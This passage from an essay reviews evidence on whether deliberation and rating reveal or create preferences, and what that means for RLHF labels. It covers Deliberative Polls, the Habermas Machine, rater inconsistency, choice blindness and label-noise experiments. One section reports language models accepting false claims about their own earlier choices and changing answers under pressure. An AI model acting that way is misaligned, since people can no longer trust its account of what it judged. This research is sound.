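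Participants in the two polls arrived at the same first choice, but their best-fitting lines ended up different. Both polls began with the order fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, purchases. The SWEPCO participants kept that order, while the best fit for the CPL participants became renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, purchases. I would not make much of this difference, since the regions may have differed to begin with and only slightly more than half of the rankings fitted either line.

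### Which part of the process changes minds?

A Deliberative Poll combines reading, thinking, expert testimony and talk. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used the New Haven poll to separate the effects of some of these. The 133 participants sat in 16 groups. Eight groups discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the future of the local airport in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the same questions by telephone before the weekend, again after the first session, and again at the end of the weekend. The revenue-sharing scale ran from −1 (full local control) to 1 (voluntary or state-encouraged sharing). The table gives the average shift towards sharing.

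| | Interview to end of first session | End of first session to end of weekend |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue sharing first** | +0.313 | +0.090 |
| **Airport first** | −0.012 | +0.318 |

Opinion moved mostly when people discussed the issue. Both halves had received the same briefing materials, and Farrar and colleagues had randomly assigned the order of the issues, so home reading and local news cannot explain the gap after the first session. Over the two stages, the halves shifted by totals of about 0.40 and 0.31, a similar distance in the same direction, although they discussed the issues in opposite orders. This fits the view that deliberation uncovers preferences, but the experiment did not vary the order of speakers, and an average over eight groups can hide large differences between them.

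Opinion on the airport moved by only about 0.11 overall. Most of that change had happened by the end of the first session, even in the groups that had not yet discussed the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought and argued about the airport, so an organised discussion had less to change.

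Each New Haven session included an expert panel as well as small-group talk, so the results do not isolate the effect of conversation. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the earlier change to "deliberation within", in which people weigh reasons in their own heads. If that is typical, a person could often reach the same preference alone, given good evidence and time to think. But this was one jury, and the information came first, so the jurors may have made the easier changes before the discussion could prompt them.

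*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the same question. The 1,173 Americans in the final sample discussed one of three policies by text in 391 groups of three. One policy was a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes either watching an unrelated video, writing answers to reflection prompts, or talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, and had instructions not to steer them.

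On a seven-point scale, the chatbot users moved by an average of 0.42 points before the discussion, the writers by 0.30 and the video watchers by 0.24. During the discussion, the chatbot users moved less than the video watchers, by 0.55 points against 0.70. From start to finish, the chatbot users moved by 0.73 points, the writers by 0.76 and the video watchers by 0.79, with no significant difference between them.

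Reflection seems to have brought forward some of the change that discussion would otherwise have produced. If so, that part of the change did not depend on talking to those two particular people. But everyone eventually joined a discussion, so the experiment does not show what views people would have reached through reflection alone. Nor do equal amounts of change mean that people reached the same views, since two people can each move one point in opposite directions. This is less of a concern because the average direction of change on each policy did not differ between conditions.

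Some of the movement was probably noise. The video watchers had no new information about the policy, yet their answers moved by 0.24 points. The chatbot users' answers moved by a total of 0.97 points across the two stages but ended 0.73 points from where they started, so some people must have partly reversed their earlier changes.

### Does it matter who is in the group?

People may change their minds in a discussion because they weigh the arguments, or because they want approval, dislike conflict or defer to confident speakers. Luskin and colleagues reasoned that these social pressures should change a group's opinions in three ways. Members' opinions should become more alike (homogenisation), and the group's average opinion should move towards the nearer extreme (polarisation) and towards the initial views of its male, better-educated or richer members (domination). If people mostly weigh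 the arguments, each of these changes should happen in roughly half of cases.

A study of 21 Deliberative Polls examined 372 groups and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Homogenisation occurred in 59.5% of these combinations, but it was slight. The standard deviation within groups fell by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a typical group of 20, two people each moving 0.1 towards the average would have a larger effect. Polarisation occurred in 45.4% of cases, and domination in 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage. Individual participants still changed their positions, by 0.20 on average.

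These results are strong evidence against conformity as the main cause of change, but weaker evidence about whether every group would have reached the same conclusion. Suppose a nurse who has seen carers collapse from exhaustion persuades one group to favour reply B, while a man who regrets missing his father's last year persuades another to favour A. Over hundreds of groups, influences like these could cancel out and leave no general tendency towards polarisation or domination, even though each group's conclusion depended on who was in it.

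*The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, describes three American experiments that tested this dependence more directly. Researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 discussion groups, so some people joined others who mostly shared their opinions and some did not. The group's opinion influenced individuals' later answers on only four of 34 questions, when chance alone would produce one or two such results at the usual 5% threshold. Changing the size of the group, publicising members' survey answers and making the moderator more active had no effect on opinions.

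This is the best evidence here that people's final opinions do not depend much on who else is in their group. But the researchers measured each group by the opinions its members brought with them, which would not identify an unusually persuasive member. Survey answers are also noisy enough to hide a weak influence. And all participants received the same briefing materials and videos, which could have moved every group the same way.

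Deliberative Polls are also designed to keep participants from forming a group opinion. The organisers do not ask for consensus, and they discourage votes and shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues expect opinions to become more alike when a group has to decide something together. But the case that discussion creates a want is also strongest for joint decisions, because members may come to want to keep to an understanding they reached together. The polls are therefore a poor place to look for that kind of want.

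### Groups that produce a common statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked groups for something closer to a shared view. They built a system of language models called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. The members, who never talk to one another directly, then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to revise it.

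The researchers measured agreement by the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main sets of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions but received no common statement, and agreement did not change.

Something about working on a common text therefore brought people together, not just learning what the others thought. The AI may not have been the cause. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

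Participants' own reports are harder to interpret. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, but in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group statement. Someone who thinks deliberation uncovers preferences would say these participants had found a better description of what they already believed. Taylor could answer that finding the words had helped to settle what they believed.

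The way the system works also gives some support to the view that deliberation uncovers preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the predicted rankings and simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. The predictions rely on what people wrote at the start, so people's reactions to a statement not yet drafted must depend partly on views they already held.

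Tessler and colleagues also checked whether opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction. They recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK and gave every group the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of growing support for national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

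The uncovering view predicts consistent shifts like these, which did not all favour one political side. But they are shifts in the assembly's average, which does not show how much the groups' final positions varied. All five shifts were also towards agreement with the statement as worded, so participants may simply have become more inclined to agree with statements in general. Reversing the wording for half the participants would have tested this.

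The same machine also wrote every group's statements. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This makes a simple political slant less likely, but the test would not detect every influence shared across groups, such as an argument the machine left out of all the statements.

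### Telling learning from constitution

These studies suggest that on public policy questions the particular group matters less than one might expect, and that evidence and private thought can produce much of the change. They do not show that people already had full-consideration attitudes. If a resident's support for A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, she may have moved towards a full-consideration attitude of 0.7 or away from one of 0.2, or she may never have had one. Her two answers are the same in each case. A control group can show that the discussion caused the change, but not whether she learned what she already wanted or came to want something new.

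Constitution poses a further problem because it concerns what a person wants, and the scale records only how strongly she wants it. One resident might support A at 0.7 before the meeting for reasons of her own, and at 0.7 afterwards because it is what the town worked out together. She has acquired a new want, but her score is the same. Another might go from 0.3 to 0.8 because she learned what residential care costs, without acquiring a want of that kind. The size of a shift is therefore not evidence for or against constitution.

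A better experiment would involve a community with a real decision to make, such as what a local chatbot should say about caring for parents. Researchers would randomly assign some residents to groups of eight, which would discuss the question and try to reach a common position. Each group member would have a counterpart who watched a recording of the discussion alone and had the same time to think. Members and counterparts would hear the same arguments in the same order and differ only in whether they took part. If they ended with similar views, taking part was not necessary to reach them.

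The experiment would need many groups to show whether a group's final answers depend on the course of its discussion. With individual answers spread as before, chance alone would give the averages of groups of eight a standard deviation of about 0.09. If discussion added independent differences between groups with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance of the averages would rise by about a third. Around 100 groups would give a fair chance of detecting that increase. Researchers could also choose the first speaker at random to see whether the opening argument has a lasting effect.

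Every group would then hear the main arguments from all the others. This should bring the groups closer together if they had reached different conclusions only because each had missed something, whereas more of the difference should remain if they had created different preferences.

Finally, the researchers would ask each resident what she would want if the rest of her group turned out not to hold the agreed view. Someone persuaded by the arguments would have little reason to change her answer, but someone who wanted to keep to a common understanding would have one, because that understanding would no longer exist. The counterparts who watched alone would answer the same question about the group they had watched. If their answers changed as much as the members' did, deference to a majority would be the more likely explanation. If only the members' answers changed, that would be evidence that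 taking part in the discussion had become part of what they wanted.

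## Do raters' labels report preferences they already had?

Most raters work alone, comparing one pair of replies after another. RLHF treats each click as a report of a preference the rater already had. Long before RLHF, survey researchers and psychologists doubted that people's answers work this way. Two of their findings, from 1964 and 1971, underlie much of the recent criticism of labels.

### Answers without opinions

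In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Answers were least stable on whether government or private business should run things like housing and utilities. Converse thought most people had probably never considered this question before being interviewed and would not consider it again until the next interview. He later called such answers non-attitudes, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

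People's loyalty to a political party changed much less than their opinion on any policy, and their views on school desegregation and job guarantees changed less than their views on foreign aid. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Most raters have probably thought about what they owe their parents, so a choice between reply A (duty to family) and reply B (personal plans) may be more like an answer about desegregation than one about utilities.

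We also can't tell from Converse's figure how many people lacked an opinion. Suppose 30% of people hold a firm view and the other 70% guess each time. Half of the guessers will repeat themselves, so 65% of people, or 13 in 20, will take the same side twice. The figure would also be about 65% if everyone had a real leaning and expressed it 77% of the time. Interviewing each person ten times would distinguish the two cases, provided nobody's view changed in between. About 30% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case, and about 8% in the second. RLHF datasets rarely contain even two labels from the same person on the same pair.

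### Preferences that depend on the question

A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. By contrast, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* that people could express clear preferences that contradicted each other.

They offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same:

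Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs like this. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers report how much a student values the bets, anyone who chooses the safe bet should also ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they said they preferred the safe bet just as strongly when their prices later contradicted that choice as when they didn't.

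Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute these reversals to the different ways people price bets and choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the risk, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. The reversals persisted when 14 other students played for real money and had three chances to think about each answer. When these students chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher about 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

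By 1995 Slovic had turned findings like this into a general thesis. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people build a preference when someone asks for one, using whichever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Some RLHF projects ask raters to choose between replies, and others ask them to score each reply on a scale. If raters reverse their preferences as the students did, a reward model trained on choices could favour one reply while a model trained on scores favoured another, and hiring more raters would not show which was right.

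### One reply, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts.

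Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items that were similar in meaning and that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither percentage is a reliable measure of how often people contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the rest, the participant may have liked one reply more than the other. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues report about 55% for a wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and they judged only three of those to be the same request in different words. In one of the other four, one prompt is about gaining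 the trust of children under 12 online and the other is about gaining the trust of teenagers, and a rater could reasonably score these differently.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. But the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, so most people were fairly steady even on requests that few of them could have considered before.

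Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to explain the inconsistencies by sorting responses into four types.

| Response | Where the answer comes from | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude** | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Scores swing widely when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| **Constructed preference** | The rater builds a preference from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording when the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
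| **Measurement artefact** | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | Scores make no sense, such as a high mark for a reply that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| **Genuine preference** | The rater has real values or tastes, perhaps not fully settled | Scores hold steady over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's related views and behaviour | Train on it and allow for disagreement between people |

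To tell these apart, they recommend four tests of consistency. Researchers can show the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. The version that takes the fewest resources repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. None of the tests would identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the engineers meant "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

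They applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where a participant had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant typed "Hello", received a friendly greeting and an offer of help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive.

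Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also didn't observe what the participants were thinking. They classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants saw up to four replies together at the start of a conversation, so the same greeting might look better beside poor replies than beside good ones. That might explain a smaller difference in scores, but the three scores for "Hello" would still be strange.

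A rater's scores can also change while her label stays the same. If she gives reply A 87 points one day and 54 the next, but gives reply B 30 points both days, she prefers A each time. A reward model trained on her choices would get the same label from either day.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects what engineers would conclude from the PluriHarms scores. For each rater, they divided the variation in her scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected from grouping her scores at random. Raters with low ratios, whom they regard as more consistent, gave prompts harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average.

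They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results, based on simulated panels of five raters, are harder to interpret. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. The reported figure is close only to the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

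A more serious problem with the ratio is that it can count careful reading as inconsistency. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from innocent to dangerous, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who gives 20 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to both. This could also explain why "consistent" raters gave higher scores, since anyone who reacts strongly to an alarming theme will tend to score every prompt on it highly. The result shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict on borderline prompts, but not that removing the inconsistent ones brings the verdict closer to what people think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

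### When someone swaps a rater's choice

A rater who never contradicts herself may still hold her preferences only weakly. Wenbin Wu tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a technique psychologists developed by secretly swapping photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On four trials, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better.

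Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen a reply explaining that people associated the planet Venus with Lucifer. When the page instead showed a muddled reply that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

That participant was not typical. People gave reasons that clearly came from the reply in front of them in only 21% of swapped trials. In 34.5%, their reasons matched the reply they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered what they liked about it without noticing, or without saying, that the text had changed. In another 35.5%, they wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".

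The experiment doesn't measure how many labels are false. The software recorded each choice before the swap, and that choice would have been the label in a real dataset, where nobody secretly swaps replies. The 91% figure shows that people seldom challenge a false account of a choice they have just made. They may have had no firm preference, or they may have had one and forgotten which paragraph satisfied it. The topic probably matters too. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals researchers made to their stated moral views. A rater who had chosen a reply about duty to family might well notice if the next page showed one about personal plans as her choice.

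In a separate experiment on wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies in a small model. Halving it in a larger model took about 33%. But accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred reply higher, barely changed at first. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

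The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose 75% of raters prefer reply A, which gives a score gap of 1.10. If a share *s* of the labels flips at random, the recorded share for A becomes *s* + (1 − 2*s*) × 0.75. With 30% of labels flipped, that is 60%, and the gap falls to 0.41. A still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which reply scores higher will miss the change. Wu did far more damage by reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Raters seem most likely to improvise on those pairs.

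Finally, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best reply, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring reply was no better than choosing at random. This was bound to happen, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the scores that every damaged reward model gave its own picks rose steadily as the number of replies increased, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would have thought selection was working. Wu chose the error rates for these tests rather than deriving them from the human experiment.

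Language models used in place of people can have the same problem. Wu told 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When the record included a model's choice but not its reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. Simple pressure had a larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

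### Do people reward what they said they wanted?

If raters bring preferences to the task, the priorities they state beforehand should help predict what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* with data from PRISM, whose participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they talked to any model. The analysis covered 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies.

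The answer depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, for example treating numbers and names as a sign of factual content. People who cared more about a quality gave these features an average of only 0.08 extra rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply. By this measure, people gave an average of 0.93 extra points for the qualities they had prioritised. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, so it didn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

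Participants therefore had priorities before they rated anything, and those priorities had some connection with their ratings. But they had stated the priorities only a short time earlier, and may have constructed them for the survey. The stated priorities also left out length, which the survey never mentioned but which was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured.

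People's own requests were more informative about length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Chen and colleagues also found evidence that participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length. But when they estimated these weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations showed that with about six conversations per person, the estimates would disagree even if the differences were real, so a rater with a stable preference can look inconsistent because researchers have too few of her ratings.

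### Could it all be noise?

Defenders of RLHF can argue that raters who contradict themselves may be careless, since a bored rater who drags the slider without reading can still have firm views about family duty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks.

The three equivalent PluriHarms pairs allow a rough test of whether carelessness or wording explains the changes in people's scores. Carelessness should scatter scores without favouring either version, whereas wording that makes a request sound more alarming should shift the average. The average for the two reactor prompts shifted from 79.6 to 64.7, so wording may explain part of that result. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people changed their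 scores by more than 30 points. Carelessness would produce this pattern, but so would wording that pushed different people in opposite directions. Three pairs are far too few to show which explanation is usually right.

A stronger reply is that statisticians can already handle unreliable answers by adding a term for each rater's carelessness or each item's difficulty to the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these extensions exist but argue that the four types of response need different treatment. Better modeling of the noise cannot recover a preference from a non-attitude, because the rater has none.

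Richer models help when raters have a leaning but express it unreliably, provided there are repeated labels. They can't determine what the leaning is when it depends on context. Suppose a rater chooses A 80% of the time after reading about a lonely widower and 20% of the time after reading about an exhausted carer. A model that includes both contexts can estimate both percentages correctly. But she will choose A 74% of the time overall if nine in ten tasks follow the widower, and 50% if the tasks are evenly divided. Someone has to decide which mixture should represent her, and more data about her choices won't settle that.

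### Why consistent answers are not enough

Ghafouri and colleagues think labels are sound when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist across time and context, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. These are sensible conditions for useful labels, but a rater could meet them and still have formed her preference during the task.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He also priced both bets three times, asking 400 points for the safe bet each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. Someone who saw only his choices would have concluded that he had a stable preference for the safe bet, but his prices alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. He was consistent within each method because he approached the task the same way each time.

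In 2003, the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a more general form of this, which they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy various products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, yet nearly everyone offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball. An irrelevant number had influenced the general level of the offers, while the offers for different products stayed in a sensible order. Later replications found weaker effects, but the experiment shows why orderly answers need not come from values that people already held.

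The same thing could happen to raters. Suppose two people have no view about what grown children owe their parents. One reads the case of the lonely widower first and chooses A, while the other reads the case of the exhausted carer first and chooses B. Each then treats that first decision as a precedent, favouring duty a little more when the parent is sicker and a little less when the child is poorer. After 100 cases, each person's answers would be consistent with one another and would stay the same when items were repeated, reworded or reordered. An engineer would conclude that the two people had different values, though they differed only in which case they read first.

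Asking each of them again would not reveal this, so researchers would have to randomize which case each rater sees first, using a large number of raters, and compare the groups' later labels. The groups should give similar answers on average if the raters already had their preferences, but would continue to differ if the first case had set a precedent, however consistent each rater had become. A rater whose view of family duty came from an equally accidental event in her childhood would rightly pass this test, because she would have held that view before anyone asked her for a label.

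## Does giving feedback, or using the trained system, change what people want afterwards?

Raters choose between replies hundreds of times, and each choice could affect what they prefer next. Far more people use the finished model, and they read and borrow from what it writes. To show that rating or using a model changes what people want, an experiment needs measurements before and after, a later follow-up and a comparison group. Few experiments have all of these, so it matters which ones each experiment lacks.

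### Do people come to like what they chose?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. People rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, in which giving up an attractive item causes discomfort that people relieve by thinking better of the one they chose. If so, a rater who hesitates between reply A (duty to family) and reply B (personal plans) will value A more after choosing it.

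In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the gap between people's ratings of two items can widen after they choose one, even if their preferences don't change. Suppose a woman values one painting at 6 and another at 4, but at first misjudges both and rates each of them 5. Because the ratings are tied, the experimenter asks her to choose between the two. She takes the painting she values at 6, and the second time she rates them correctly, at 6 and 4. The gap has grown from zero to two points in favour of the painting she chose, although she values both as she did at the start.

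Averaging over many people doesn't remove this error, because the experimenter always measures the gap in the direction of the choice, and people tend to choose what they already value more. If they do so only 75% of the time, the gap still grows by an average of 1 point (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2).

Chen and Risen tested the argument by having some participants rate paintings twice before choosing, so the choice couldn't affect either rating. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports that these participants' ratings spread apart just as much as those of people who chose between the two ratings. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof but rescued part of the result. The example of the two paintings doesn't depend on the proof.

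Researchers have since used designs that avoid the problem. One subtracts the spread found among people who choose last. Another makes the choice uninformative. In an experiment that Johansson and colleagues describe, people rated holiday destinations and then chose between two whose names supposedly flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, so the choices could not reveal what people liked. Yet people rated the destination they had "chosen" higher afterwards, and a follow-up found traces of the change up to three years later.

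*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with designs of this kind, covering 2,191 people. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished null results explained it. But *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect of merely having chosen in a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions with real incentives. One possible reason is that a gamble's stated prizes and odds leave less room for reinterpretation than a painting, a holiday or advice about a sick parent.

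On balance, people probably do come to like some things a little more because they chose them. But these studies measured how people felt about the item they had chosen. A rater may never see the same reply again, so becoming fonder of it hardly matters. Choosing would shape her values only if she also became fonder of other replies that stress duty, which these studies did not measure.

### Choices that people only think they made

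Choice blindness experiments also avoid Chen and Risen's objection, because the experimenter controls what people believe they chose. Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants also explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of these, the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants later chose from all 15 pairs again, with no tricks.

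When the experimenter handed participants the face they had chosen, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face only 57% of the time, including the third of swaps they noticed at some point. When they never noticed the swap, they chose their original face 44% of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected slightly more often.

Johansson and colleagues take the 93% as evidence that people had definite preferences, which would make it hard to dismiss the effect of the swaps by saying that people didn't care which face they chose. But the experiment may have produced some of that consistency, since people had just explained why they liked the face they were holding. If believing that one chose a face raises the chance of choosing it again by as much as a swap lowers it, people would have repeated about 75% of their choices without any feedback.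 On that assumption, people had real leanings, and their belief about which face they had chosen raised or lowered that figure by about 18 percentage points.

A second experiment tested whether people simply liked the faces they had looked at for longer. Participants held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They later repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for participants who thought they had chosen the rejected face. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Both experiments took place within one session, so they didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

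In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for a week and used questions closer to the ones that divide raters. Participants at Lund University in Sweden rated their agreement with 12 policy proposals, such as transferring control of elementary schools from local councils to the state, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant on a tablet. The software had moved two of those answers to the opposite side of the scale.

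Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week after that. The table shows the average shift towards the false answer, in points. It compares altered answers with unaltered ones, and accepted alterations with corrected ones.

| | Minutes later | One week later |
|---|---|---|
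| **First experiment (140 people), all altered answers** | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| **First experiment, accepted alterations** | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| **Second experiment (232 people), all altered answers** | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| **Second experiment, accepted alterations** | 20.9 | 13.8 |

The large shifts for accepted alterations probably exaggerate the effect. People accepted alterations mainly where they had been less sure of their original answer, and such answers may change even without an alteration. The rows for all altered answers are a fairer test, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. They still show a shift of five to seven points after a week. Strandberg and colleagues then told participants what had happened, so nobody knows how long the shift would have lasted.

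Half the participants only confirmed each answer, while the others also explained it. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who explained it shifted about ten points further in the minutes that followed. The length of the explanation made no clear difference. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, according to which people work out what they think partly by observing what they have done, as they would with someone else. On this account, a person who sees her own mark beside a policy and hears herself defending it concludes that she supports it.

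Raters in ordinary feedback projects sometimes choose the wrong answer by mistake, even though nobody secretly alters their choices. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who prefers A but happens to pick B might later infer that she likes B. Asking raters to justify each choice could strengthen this effect, although it might also help them notice their errors. Participants in Wu's study of chatbot replies did not object to most swaps, so raters may also accept a mistaken choice as their own. This does not show whether their later labels would follow that choice.

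### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied a task closer to a rater's job, in which people made many comparisons on a moral question over several days. In each session, participants read descriptions of 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

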